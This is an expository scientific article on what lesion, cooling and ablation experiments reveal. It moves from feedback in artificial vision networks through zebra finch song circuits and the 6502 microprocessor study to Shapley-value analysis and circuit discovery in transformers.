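In an artificial network, a researcher can remove feedback at two different times. Leaving it out before training tests what a network can learn without it. Cutting it after training tests what the finished network relies on. The two can give opposite answers, as in these invented accuracies for two networks:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
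| Trained and tested with feedback | 80% | 80% |
| Trained with feedback, which is then cut | 50% | 78% |
| Trained without feedback | 79% | 65% |

Network A depends heavily on its feedback, but another network with the same design can learn to do almost as well without any. Network B hardly uses its feedback after training, but it would have learned much less without it.

Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2019) built something like Network B in *Recurrent Feedback Improves Feedforward Representations in Deep Neural Networks* by adding feedback and lateral connections to VGG16, a standard image network. The trained network coped better with noise and partly covered objects, even in the first feedforward pass, before any activity could have travelled around a loop, because training with the loops had improved the feedforward weights. Cutting the loops afterwards would leave that part of the benefit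 in place, so an experimenter who saw only the small effect of the cut would underestimate what feedback had done.

Cooling the cortex of an adult monkey is comparable to removing feedback from an artificial network after training, because the animal's other connections developed with feedback present and have no time to reorganise. Most studies of feedback in artificial networks compare designs that differ before training, so they don't test what happens when a trained network loses its feedback.

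A few studies do change the feedback in a trained network. *Feedback promotes efficient-coding while regulating bias in recurrent neural networks* trained a three-layer recurrent network to reproduce six inputs, one of which came up more often than the others. Every hidden layer came to hold more information about the frequent input, which is efficient when resources are limited but makes rare inputs harder to represent. The researchers then reduced the feedback from the last hidden layer without retraining the network. This magnified the bias in the network's representations, and they concluded that feedback helps regulate it.

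This inference resembles the one that Gregory warned about with his howling radio. Weakening the feedback makes the network more biased, but restraining bias may not be the feedback's function. The other layers learned their weights while receiving stronger feedback, and weakening it may upset a balance that another part of the network maintains. Retraining the network with the weaker feedback would help to separate these possibilities. If the bias then returned to normal, the network could evidently regulate it by other means.

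Another approach is to vary the strength of feedback. Alamia, Mozafari and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of feedback in image recognition under noise*, gave networks feedback that carries predictions about the activity of earlier layers, and optimised how much each layer used it. The optimal strength increased as the images became noisier, and in deeper networks it increased most in the lower layers. They found this in three networks of different depths and with various kinds of noise. Cooling MT similarly had its largest effect for faint bars, although cooling V2 and V3 did not. The optimal strength shows how much feedback is useful for the task, not how much a network trained at one fixed strength relies on it.

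### Feedback that helps only with dropout

*Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models* (Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2025; published in *Patterns* in 2026) is the most careful comparison of networks trained with and without feedback. Earlier studies often compared a purely feedforward network with one that had both lateral and feedback connections, so they could not separate the effects of the two connection types. In an exception that Greco and colleagues mention, Kietzmann and colleagues ablated each type and found that lateral connections mattered more, both for recognising objects and for matching brain recordings. Other studies gave the recurrent network more adjustable weights, or trained only one network of each design, although two networks of the same design can differ considerably because of their random starting weights.

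Greco and colleagues gave all their networks the same three convolutional layers and lateral connections. Half also had a feedback connection from the top layer to the bottom one, but both types had the same total number of weights. The researchers trained several networks of each type. Every network processed each image for ten steps and gave an answer at each step.

They also varied dropout, a training method that repeatedly silences a new random selection of units, in this case half of them. Because any unit may be silenced, the network tends to spread information across many units. Dropout is therefore a form of ablation used for training rather than testing.

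On ordinary images, all four types of network reached about 70% accuracy, and those without feedback did slightly better. The researchers then replaced a growing share of each image's pixels with random noise, up to 95%. On these noisy images, the networks with feedback that were trained with dropout were the most accurate of the four types. Among networks trained without dropout, those with feedback did worse.

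A second test changed each image in a way designed to cause errors:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here L is a network's error on the image x, and the gradient ∇ₓL is how the error changes with each pixel. The attack changes every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the error. Networks with both feedback and dropout again did best, but under strong attacks, feedback also helped the networks trained without dropout. Greco and colleagues say that feedback makes networks robust only in combination with dropout, which holds for pixel noise but is too strong a claim for these attacks.

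Greco says in idw's *Brain research* (2026), which announced the published paper, that the team had assumed feedback alone would be sufficient. The researchers interpret dropout as a simple stand-in for the random variability of real neurons. They conclude that feedback and variability work together, with variability stopping units from depending too closely on one another and feedback keeping the whole population's activity stable.

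A control experiment in the published version weakens the biological part of this interpretation. Maier (2026) explains in *Feedback Needs Noise* that the researchers replaced dropout with random noise added to the units' activity, which is at least as natural a model of variable neurons. The networks were then less robust, and feedback gave no advantage. Leaving dropout on during testing made every network less accurate, so the benefit comes from how dropout affects learning. Maier also points out that the noise in the images changed at every step, so any recurrent network could average out some of it, and that the researchers calculated the attacks on a separate small network, which makes them relatively weak.

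In the networks with feedback, the layer that combines the two streams formed image representations that resembled the feedback signal more than the feedforward one, and dropout strengthened this resemblance. This suggests that the trained networks rely on feedback, but the evidence is correlational. The direct test would be to cut the feedback connection and measure accuracy. The design includes a partial version of that test, because feedback first arrives at the second step, so the networks produce their first answer without it. However, lateral activity also starts to circulate after the first step, so comparing early and late answers can't isolate the effect of feedback.

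In *Deep Feedback Models*, Calhas and Oliveira (2026) report a more favourable result for feedback. Their networks with feedback consistently outperformed feedforward counterparts at recognising objects and marking out their shapes, especially with noisy images or little training data. This is compatible with the finding of Greco and colleagues, who tested what feedback adds to a network that is already recurrent, whereas Calhas and Oliveira compared feedback networks with ones that had no recurrence. Their feedback networks refine an internal state over time, so some of the benefit may come from recurrence of any kind.

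### Feedback that multiplies

In these networks, feedback is just another input. The MT experiment suggested that feedback in the cortex instead amplifies a response that other inputs have started. Tugsbayar et al. (2026), in *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, built this property into networks with four visual and three auditory areas. A unit's response to feedforward input F and feedback B is F × m(B), where m is never less than 1, so feedback can strengthen a response but can't start or reduce one.

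The researchers compared networks that connected vision and hearing in different ways. In the version based on human anatomy, visual areas sent feedforward signals to auditory areas and received feedback from them. A second version reversed these directions, and others assigned them at random. Each network learned to identify either images with the help of sounds or sounds with the help of images. The cue from the other sense was sometimes misleading, and the network had to learn when to ignore it.

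The wiring changed how the networks handled conflicts between sight and sound. Given an ambiguous image and a mismatched sound, the network with human-like wiring tended to rely on the image from early in training, while the others had to learn to do so. The same preference for vision appeared when the task was to identify sounds, and people show a similar bias. All the networks did equally well at learning to recognise clear images without sound, so the wiring had not simply made one network better at vision.

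One of the reviewers of *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences* noted that purely multiplying feedback could impair performance on the visual tasks, and that good results required feedback that also drives units weakly by itself. Accuracy improved with this mixed feedback. But a network with the same connections, all of them ordinary driving ones, was about as accurate as the human-like network, so one could not tell from accuracy whether a network had feedback of the cortical kind, much as one would expect from unrolling. The bias did differ, varying more from one training run to another in the network with only driving connections.

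eLife's editors judged the evidence solid for the claim that feedback wiring produces lasting biases, and only partial for a general framework that predicts behaviour. Like the networks with dropout, these differed before training. The results show what a given wiring encourages a network to learn, and cutting the feedback in a trained copy could show whether the visual bias still depends on it.

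### Using networks and cortex to test each other

The networks of Greco and colleagues show that feedback can protect recognition from noise under one method of training, but they provide no evidence that vlPFC does this in monkeys. They also lack much of the complexity of cortical feedback. In V1, for example, excitatory feedback can suppress a neuron by exciting the inhibitory neurons around it, but the networks' feedback multiplies activity by a number of at least 1, so it can never suppress it.

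The muscimol result is strong evidence against a purely feedforward model that ends at IT as a description of the cortex, however well the model predicts normal responses, because it has no later stage whose loss could change IT. The result is much less useful for choosing among recurrent models, because any model in which IT uses a signal from the prefrontal cortex will probably do worse without it, whether the signal carries a guess about the object, directs attention to part of the image, or amplifies weak activity.

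Individual images could provide a sharper test. A researcher could train several recurrent models, cut the prefrontal connection in each, and list the images each model then gets wrong. Models with similar average accuracy might fail on quite different images, and only some of the lists should match the images that monkeys fail on under muscimol. Kar et al. were able to measure differences between individual images. The performance gap between AlexNet and the monkeys on an image predicted how late the object could be identified from IT activity, with a correlation of 0.44, and was a better predictor than the object's size, the clutter around it, or whether it was partly hidden.

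## Motor circuits: slowing by cooling, side effects and recovery

Muscimol and deep cooling stop an area's output, whereas cooling the area by only a few degrees slows its neurons but leaves them firing. Mild cooling can therefore test whether a circuit sets the pace of a behaviour. If it does, cooling the circuit should slow the behaviour to a corresponding degree. If the circuit only passes commands on, cooling it should delay every command by about the same short time and leave the pace unchanged.

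### Slowing a zebra finch's song

An adult male zebra finch sings one song all his life. Its core is a motif of several syllables in a fixed order. The motif lasts 0.5 to 1 second, and its length varies by only about 1% between performances. Two forebrain areas control the song. HVC (the letters are its full name) sends signals to RA, which drives the neurons that control breathing and the vocal organ.

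In *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, Long and Fee (2008) placed a small electric cooler over HVC on both sides of the brain to find out where the song's timing comes from. All ten birds sang more slowly, with motifs 17 to 45% longer, but the sound of the syllables hardly changed. Over the first 6.5 °C of cooling, the motif lengthened by an average of 2.83% per degree. Other parts of the song stretched by similar amounts.

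| Part of the song | Lengthening per degree of HVC cooling |
|---|---|
| Fine structure within syllables | 2.88% |
| Start of one syllable to the start of the next | 3.05% |
| Silent gaps between syllables | 3.70% |
| Start of one motif to the start of the next | 3.19% |

These figures are evidence against a separate clock outside HVC. If the breathing centres, for example, timed the start of each syllable independently of HVC, the syllables would have kept their usual spacing.

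Long and Fee then cooled RA in four birds with gold probes, which lowered its temperature by up to 10 °C. The song slowed slightly, but the probes also cooled HVC about 30% as much as RA. Cooling HVC by 3 °C should alone lengthen the motif by about 8.5%. After correcting for this, they found no effect of RA on timing.

A negative result like this needs evidence that the cooling affected RA. In anaesthetised birds, cooling reduced the steady firing of RA neurons 2.5-fold, but the bursts that HVC triggers in RA remained about as frequent. RA therefore seems to follow the timing it receives from HVC.

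### A chain in HVC or a loop through the brain

Each HVC neuron that projects to RA fires one burst of about 6 milliseconds per motif, and different neurons fire at different moments. Long and Fee suggested that these neurons form a chain in which each group sets off the next. In such a chain, cooling would lengthen every step, and the delays would add up.

HVC is also part of a loop. RA sends signals to the brainstem, the brainstem to a nucleus of the thalamus called Uva, and Uva back to HVC. Each burst in HVC could therefore depend on activity that has just travelled around this loop. Hamaguchi, Tanaka and Mooney argued for such an account in *A Distributed Recurrent Network Contributes to Temporally Precise Vocalizations* (2016).

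Both accounts predict that cooling HVC slows the song. Suppose each step of the song takes a milliseconds inside HVC and b milliseconds elsewhere, and one degree of cooling lengthens a by a proportion p. The song then slows by

p × a / (a + b)

In a pure chain, b is 0, so the measured slowing of 2.83% means that p is 2.83%. A loop in which HVC takes up 39% of each step would slow the song by the same amount if p were 7.2%.

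The likely size of p gives some support to the loop. The Q10 of a process is the factor by which its speed changes over 10 °C. *How do temperature robust neural networks in HVC encode for Birdsong timing features?*, a 2022 conference abstract, gives a Q10 of more than 2 for the ion channels of neurons but only about 1.3 for the song. A Q10 of 2 corresponds to a p of 7.2%, so the song slows less than a chain of such channels should. But the abstract proposes to resolve the discrepancy with simulations of HVC alone, since a network can be less sensitive to temperature than its channels.

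Canaries provide another argument for the loop. *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* reports that cooling HVC by up to 5 °C stretched their songs, but further cooling broke many syllables into shorter pieces. *A circular model for song motor control in Serinus canaria* argues that a purely top-down system could not produce this. In its simulations of a loop, cooling lengthens the bursts in HVC and delays the input from Uva, and long syllables break up as they do in the birds. However, canaries sing quite differently from zebra finches, so the two species may not time their songs the same way.

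A more direct test is to cool another part of the loop. Long and Fee regarded their RA result as evidence that signals do not cycle rapidly through RA, but cooling RA would add little delay if signals pass through it very quickly. For example, if RA takes up 4% of each step and 10 °C of cooling doubles that time, the song would slow by only 4%. That could be hard to detect in four birds after a correction twice as large.

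When Hamaguchi and colleagues cooled Uva, the song slowed. A chain confined to HVC does not predict this. The slowing is consistent with a loop that includes Uva, but also with an intermediate account in which HVC produces each syllable by itself and Uva triggers the next one. Under that account, cooling Uva should lengthen the gaps between syllables much more than the syllables themselves.

### Interrupting Uva during a song

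If HVC needs a signal from Uva at every moment, disturbing Uva should stop the song at any point. If Uva only starts each syllable, the bird should finish the current syllable before stopping. Moll, Kranz and colleagues (2023), in *Thalamus drives vocal onsets in the zebra finch courtship song*, tested these predictions with brief electric pulses. Pulses to HVC stopped the song at any point, usually about 60 milliseconds after the pulse. Pulses to Uva in four birds stopped the song at the ends of syllables, or at transition points in the middle of long ones.

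Moll and colleagues also found that stimulating Uva activated about 16% of the HVC neurons that project to RA. During singing, these neurons tended to fire about 25 milliseconds before a vocalisation began. The researchers concluded that Uva starts syllables by driving these "starter cells", and that HVC does not need continuous input from the thalamus.

But electric pulses act on everything near the electrode, including axons passing through. Trusel, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, used light to excite only the Uva neurons that project to HVC, and the song continued normally in about 99% of trials. When they excited Uva and the surrounding thalamus, the song stopped at a syllable boundary in most trials. The birds also froze and blinked, even when they were not singing. A strobe light also makes finches stop singing at syllable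 boundaries, so the electric pulses may have made the birds react as if they had seen something.

Silencing Uva is a better test of whether HVC needs Uva than exciting it is. When Trusel and colleagues silenced Uva with light during a motif, the birds finished the motif but were less likely to begin another. Their lesions gave similar results. Birds that lost most of Uva but little of the tissue around it could sing their motif again within about a week, though they often failed to start it. Birds could no longer sing the motif when lesions destroyed the surrounding thalamus but largely spared Uva. Earlier lesions may therefore have made Uva look more important than it is because they also damaged the surrounding thalamus.

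Elmaleh, Kranz and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep replay reveals premotor circuit structure for a skilled behavior*, had already found signs that HVC could work without Uva. HVC replays parts of the song during sleep, and after the researchers lesioned Uva, some of the remaining sequences still crossed from one syllable to the next. The experiments by Trusel and colleagues, published in *Nature* and announced in UT Southwestern's *Birds' songs may help unlock brain patterns behind speech* (2026), are strong evidence that a sequence already under way in HVC can finish the motif without Uva.

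Silencing Uva tests whether the song needs it, but Uva could still affect the song's speed, which is what cooling tests. Uva stays active throughout the motif, and Trusel and colleagues suggest that it might act like a metronome that helps the two sides of the brain stay synchronized. If so, a late signal from a cooled Uva could slow the song, even though the song would continue with no signal at all. Measuring the song's speed while Uva is silenced would help test this.

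The two sides of the brain stay coordinated during the motif. Long and Fee also cooled HVC on one side only. If the sides were aligned only at the start, 6.5 °C of cooling should make the cold side fall about 0.14 seconds behind over a 0.75-second motif, which is longer than a typical syllable. Instead, the birds sang songs of normal quality at an intermediate speed. Birds have no corpus callosum, so the coordination must take another route, and the loop through the brainstem and Uva is an obvious candidate. How the two sides stay aligned when Uva is silent remains unclear.

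### Sudden silence and permanent loss

*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) compared temporary inactivation with permanent lesions of the same brain areas. In zebra finches, temporarily inactivating NIf, a forebrain area that sends input to HVC, badly degraded the song, but the song recovered within days after permanent lesions of NIf. In rats, temporarily inactivating motor cortex disrupted a learned sequence of movements that survives permanent lesions there.

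Lesioning NIf ultimately impaired song less than temporarily inactivating it did, even though a lesion removes at least as much. Otchy and colleagues explained the difference by recording in HVC. Suddenly silencing NIf disturbed HVC's activity. After lesions, this disturbance faded over several days as the song recovered, which suggests that HVC had adjusted to the loss of input.

Suppose an HVC neuron fires when its input reaches 10 units. It receives 8 from earlier neurons in the chain and a steady 4 from NIf. Silencing NIf leaves it with 8, so the chain stops, even though the input from NIf carried no information about what to sing. If the neuron's threshold drops to 7 over the next few days, the chain works again.

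Zeroing an attention head that always adds the same constant does similar damage. Mean ablation avoids this by replacing the head's output with its average. An experimenter can't easily do the same for the missing input in a brain, but neurons tend to restore their usual level of activity, a process called homeostatic regulation, and this may gradually make up for the loss.

The main rival explanation is that the animals relearned the behaviour with other parts of the brain. If so, the temporary inactivation correctly showed that the behaviour depended on the area, and recovery after the lesion hid this dependence.

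In rats, the evidence against relearning is strong. Kawai and colleagues, from the same laboratory, had trained rats to press a lever twice with a set pause between presses (*Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, 2015). Rats whose motor cortex they removed after training performed the movement in their own individual styles on the first day of testing after surgery, so they had had no chance to practise. Rats that lost motor cortex before training could not learn the movement, so the first group probably could not have relearned it anyway.

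The case against relearning in finches is less direct. The lesions did affect the song at first. Neurocritic (2015), in the blog post *This week in neuroblunders: optogenetics*, notes that the paper describes some of the first songs after surgery as severely degraded and unlike the originals. Finches sing so often that they get plenty of practice in a few days. However, HVC's activity recovered in parallel with the song, as homeostatic regulation predicts.

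Trusel and colleagues later removed NIf and two other areas that send input to HVC, along with most of lMAN, the main output of a circuit through the basal ganglia that young birds need to learn songs. The adult birds' songs still recovered quickly. This makes relearning a less plausible explanation for the recovery, because losing most of lMAN should have made relearning by the usual route much harder.

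Recovery can also take much longer. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics after chronic inactivation of inhibitory neurons* (2023), researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC itself. The finches' songs were badly disrupted for 30 to 90 days before becoming very similar to the originals, even though some of HVC's activity at rest remained abnormal. Relearning is also harder to rule out over such a long period.

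Sudden inactivation affects distant areas in monkeys too. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex after Brain Injury* describes recordings from the same premotor neurons before and after an injection of muscimol into primary motor cortex. Activity changed in complex ways in both hemispheres as soon as the monkeys had difficulty grasping. A movement can therefore fail while areas beyond the injected one are also working abnormally.

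The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi told The Scientist that researchers could have suspected such effects at a distance, but that nobody had demonstrated them so explicitly before Otchy's group (*Complications of Brain Manipulations*). Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, was less surprised. He said that the brain works on several timescales, so any one manipulation may reveal only part of how it works (Reardon, 2015, *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*).

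His point also applies to lesions, because the brain eventually adapts to a lesion but has no time to adapt during inactivation. The NIf results show that song depends on NIf in an unadapted brain, which establishes the second of the four claims, necessity under the tested conditions. The results provide no evidence for the fourth, that NIf computes part of the song, and the recovery after lesions counts against it.

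### Recovery from the other hemisphere

A brain can also compensate for a loss within a single trial. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) studied mice that had to remember which way to lick during a short delay. Neurons in premotor cortex fire differently during the delay depending on the movement the mouse is about to make.

One explanation of how such activity persists is positive feedback, as in the amplifier model of V1 but with the returned fraction w equal to 1. The neurons then return as much as they receive, so the activity continues after the original input has ended. But if an experimenter briefly silences the neurons, they have nothing to return, and the plan should be lost.

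Li, Daie and colleagues used light to silence premotor cortex on one side during the delay. Afterwards, the activity that distinguished the two plans quickly returned on that side. It did not return when they silenced both sides, which suggests the intact side had supplied the missing information. In mice with a severed corpus callosum, each side could still maintain planning activity on its own. The two hemispheres therefore hold partly redundant copies of the plan, and one can restore the other.

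The recordings showed that silencing one side early in the delay disrupted the plan for the movement before the network restored it. If the researchers had measured only the final lick, they might have seen little effect and wrongly concluded that the area does not help plan the movement.

Silencing one area at a time can also understate the contributions of areas in the same hemisphere. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action in mice* reports that silencing two forelimb areas together impaired performance more than silencing either alone, even when the researchers used weaker light for the combined test. Either redundancy or rapid compensation by other areas would explain this.

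Lesion studies of eye movements provide a similar example. The frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, can both send commands to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. *Methods matter*, a primer on interference techniques in animals, notes that permanent damage to either area causes only a temporary deficit, while damage to both causes a lasting one. A researcher who damaged each area separately and tested the animals only after they had recovered could conclude that neither area was involved in eye movements.

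An area can therefore contribute to a function even if silencing it has little effect, and a large effect can overstate its contribution if, as with NIf, the loss disturbs areas downstream. Wolff and Ölveczky (2018) warn in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations* that causal experiments are especially hard to interpret when a function is spread over a large network. Silencing the likely substitutes together helps reveal hidden contributions, and recording downstream helps detect these disturbances.

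Trusel and colleagues removed NIf and the other forebrain inputs to HVC in the same finches, so that one input could not compensate for the loss of another, but they left Uva intact in those birds. Their separate experiments show that HVC can complete a song without Uva or without the forebrain inputs, but do not show whether it can do so without both.

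## Lesions in systems whose design is known

Nobody knows for certain what NIf or Uva does, so researchers can't check how often silencing experiments on them give misleading results. They can test the method on systems they understand better, such as a computer chip or a network whose every connection they can read.

### Breaking a chip one transistor at a time

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried lesion experiments on the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers and games consoles, in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches, connect, which made an exact simulation possible.

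The "behaviours" were the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published transistor counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) Of the transistors needed for at least one game, about 80% were needed for every game and about 10% for only one.

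A transistor can do a general job even if damaging it stops only one game. Suppose a transistor helps an adder, a circuit that sums two numbers, carry a 1 into the next column. If only Donkey Kong adds numbers large enough to need that carry before its first frame, damaging the transistor stops Donkey Kong alone, though any other game that added such large numbers would fail too. Someone who didn't know how the chip works might call this a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording describe this kind of finding as "grossly misleading", because transistors form simple, general circuits such as adders.

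Larger lesions can be less misleading. In a 2014 thought experiment, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. Those with faulty displays all have damaged video cards, so she correctly concludes that the display needs the video card, but she still doesn't know how the card works. Jonas and Kording accept that destroying the whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but they don't count that as understanding. Cooling a cortical area is more like destroying the graphics chip than disabling a transistor, so their result is a stronger warning about lesioning single neurons than about lesioning whole areas.

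### Whether a chip is a fair test

Some neuroscientists thought the study relied on a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. He points out that evolution shaped the brain over millions of years, while a small team designed the chip. Brain circuits also change with learning and can often compensate when others fail. A chip can run many programs on the same hardware, but in the brain "the software is the hardware".

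This last difference weakens the analogy most. The chip reads each game from memory and has no wiring specifically for Donkey Kong, so no lesion study could have found a transistor specialised for that game. Animals that learn a skill change their own connections, and their brains may well contain tissue devoted to it. The chip is therefore weak evidence about how common specialised parts are in brains. But it clearly shows that a part can be necessary for only one of the behaviours tested without being specialised for it.

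The other differences mostly make the chip easier to study. It has only one type of transistor and responds identically every time, and experimenters can change anything in the simulation. Because the brain has redundancy, single lesions would reveal even less about it. Jonas and Kording therefore ask how methods that fail on a simple processor could be expected to work on a brain. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) defends their study on the grounds that researchers always try out new methods on standard or artificial data.

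Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure to understand a chip doesn't mean a whole field, with decades to develop specialised tools and theories, will fail to understand the brain. This is fair because Jonas and Kording deliberately used standard methods without a theory of the chip. They say they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), which uses the chip study to criticise current methods of interpreting AI, likewise concludes that the study had the data but lacked a prior theory of what each structure does.

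The three games are a more practical weakness. Each one uses many of the chip's functions at once, and the test ended at the first frame, so removing a transistor that matters only later in a game counted as harmless. With more games, some of the 186 transistors would probably have mattered in other games too. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation at every step.

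Their lesions also differed from cooling because they disabled each transistor by forcing it permanently on, which is closer to constant stimulation than to silencing. Forcing a transistor on has no effect when it would have been on anyway, which may account for some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed not to matter.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Redundancy would remain a problem even with a perfect set of behaviours, because the problem comes from removing one part at a time. Suppose a system has two parts, A and B, and its performance is 1 when it works and 0 when it fails. In an OR system either part is enough, in an AND system both are necessary, and in an additive system each part supplies half of the performance.

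| | OR | AND | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance with A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Performance with only one part | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Performance with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from removing A | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Loss from removing B | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Sum of the two single losses | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the OR system, either part is enough, so the losses from removing each part alone add up to zero. In the AND system, both parts are needed, so those losses add up to twice the system's total performance. The loss from a single lesion therefore measures a part's share of the performance only if the parts' contributions are additive. The frontal eye field and superior colliculus behave roughly like an OR system, since lasting problems with eye movements appear only after damage to both.

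The game theorist Lloyd Shapley (not the neuroscientist who modelled V1) proposed a way to divide a group's result fairly among its members. Applied to lesions, the method starts with every part removed and puts the parts back one at a time in a random order. A part's Shapley value is the average improvement when it returns, taken over all possible orders. For n parts,

γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

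where the sum runs over the n! orders, S is the set of parts that return before part i, and v is the performance of the system with only those parts present.

Two parts can return in only two orders. In the OR system, A adds 1 if it returns first and 0 if it returns second, and in the AND system the reverse is true. A's Shapley value is therefore ½ in both systems, and so is B's. The values now add up to the total performance, but they are the same for OR and AND, so they cannot be used to tell the two systems apart.

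The interaction between A and B distinguishes the three systems. It equals performance with both parts, minus performance with A alone, minus performance with B alone. This is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for OR, 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for AND, and 0 for the additive system.

Researchers can also separate the two effects that the Shapley value averages, which are the effect of removing A from the intact system and the effect of restoring A when both parts are missing. Removal detects A only in the AND and additive systems, and restoration detects it only in the OR and additive systems. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use these differences to sort a network's connections into the three types. In a small language model, removing one OR-type connection had little effect, and removing two AND-type connections did about as much damage as removing one.

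These shortcuts avoid testing every combination of parts, which quickly becomes impossible as the number of parts grows. A system of n parts has 2ⁿ combinations of present and missing parts, or 1,024 for ten parts and about a million for 20. The 6502 has 6.2 million pairs of transistors, and the number of all its combinations has more than a thousand digits. Testing pairs isn't always enough, because if any one of three parts can perform a function, removing two of them has no effect.

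### Many lesions in a small network

Kayson Fakhar and Claus Hilgetag compared single and multiple lesions in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022). They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people. Because the network evolved, no designer could say what each neuron was for, but the researchers could inspect every connection and lesion any combination of parts.

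They first removed one neuron at a time by cutting all its connections. Removing either of two input neurons hurt the score badly, but removing most of the others, including one called neuron 0, made little difference. They then cut one connection at a time. The most damaging cut was to the connection from neuron 0 to itself. It did more harm than removing neuron 0 entirely, which had cut that connection and ten others.

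Neuron 0 is the output for doing nothing. Input neuron −4 excites it, and neuron 0 inhibits itself through a connection to itself. Without this inhibition, neuron 0 becomes overactive, and the player stands still and gets shot.

| Lesion | Effect on play |
|---|---|
| Neuron 0's inhibition of itself | severe loss |
| Connection from −4 to neuron 0 | almost none |
| Both connections | play restored |
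| All of neuron 0 | almost none |

The third row reproduces the Sprague effect seen in cats and people. The network could not learn or adapt during the tests, so a simple arrangement of competing outputs is enough to produce the effect.

Fakhar and Hilgetag then estimated Shapley values. The 51 connections alone have about two quadrillion combinations, so the researchers sampled 1,000 random orders of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, which required around 70,000 different combinations of lesions. Neuron 0 now ranked first among the neurons, mainly because it inhibits itself. The connection from −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative value, meaning that the network did better without it on average, although cutting it alone had changed nothing. This connection and neuron 0's self-inhibition had the strongest positive interaction of any pair.

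Recording activity would not have corrected the ranking from single lesions. The changes in correlations between neurons' activity had no relationship with the Shapley values, but they tended to be largest after the lesions that lowered the score most, so a researcher could easily have mistaken them for independent confirmation of the ranking.

The Shapley ranking is debatable, though. Parts are restored in random order, so on average about half of the others are still missing when a given part returns. Its Shapley value therefore largely describes what it does in heavily damaged networks. Losing neuron 0 is harmless in the intact network, as the single lesion correctly showed. The wiring is better evidence that single lesions can mislead, because removing each neuron alone gave no hint that the network needs an inhibitory loop to keep playing.

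Shapley values also don't show what a part computes or when it acts. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares the parts of a network to the members of an orchestra. Each string player has a small Shapley value because the others can usually cover for a missing player, though losing the whole string section would be serious. The values don't show when in the piece each musician played.

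Applying the method to people is harder because researchers can't choose the lesions. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* divides the brain into 150 areas plus a remainder, which gives about 3 × 10⁴⁵ possible combinations of lesions. Any group of patients covers almost none of these, so the result depends on how well researchers can estimate the rest. Fakhar and Hilgetag suggest lesioning artificial networks modelled on the brain's wiring to predict which regions and connections are critical, then testing those predictions in living brains, for example with non-invasive stimulation in people. They would use single lesions mainly to test specific hypotheses rather than to map functions.

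### Transformers that run a known program

AI researchers can build transformers whose computations they know in advance. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns human-readable code into transformer weights. The code determines which attention heads and MLP blocks perform the computation, so researchers can check whether an ablation method finds them.

ACDC, a method for finding circuits, works backwards from a model's output and ablates one connection at a time. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves that connection out of the circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, reports that the method fully recovered the circuits of toy models when it used zero ablation. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports that a method that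 analyses patterns in attention heads' outputs scored perfectly on four Tracr tasks, such as reversing or sorting a list.

Tracr models are an easy test, however, because most of their weights and activations are zero, unlike those of ordinary trained networks. The 2024 study counted a part of a head as belonging to the true circuit if its output was not zero, so the method only had to tell active parts from inactive ones. Which circuit counts as correct can also depend on the type of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that, even in Tracr models, search methods recovered the circuit perfectly only when they used the same type of ablation that had defined it.

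Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made the test more realistic by training transformers to follow known circuits. The training used resample ablation and had three requirements:

1. The transformer gives the correct answer when nothing is ablated.
2. If a component in the circuit receives its activity from a different input, the answer changes exactly as it would in the known program.
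3. If a component outside the circuit receives its activity from a different input, the answer stays the same.

Without the third requirement, components outside the intended circuit still affected the answer. The finished models' weights were much more like those of ordinary trained transformers than Tracr models' weights are.

Gupta and colleagues then tested five search methods on 16 of these models. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked true connections above false ones. ACDC did significantly better than three of the others. On a randomly chosen model, it would have about a 74% chance of outscoring the one that learns which components it can switch off.

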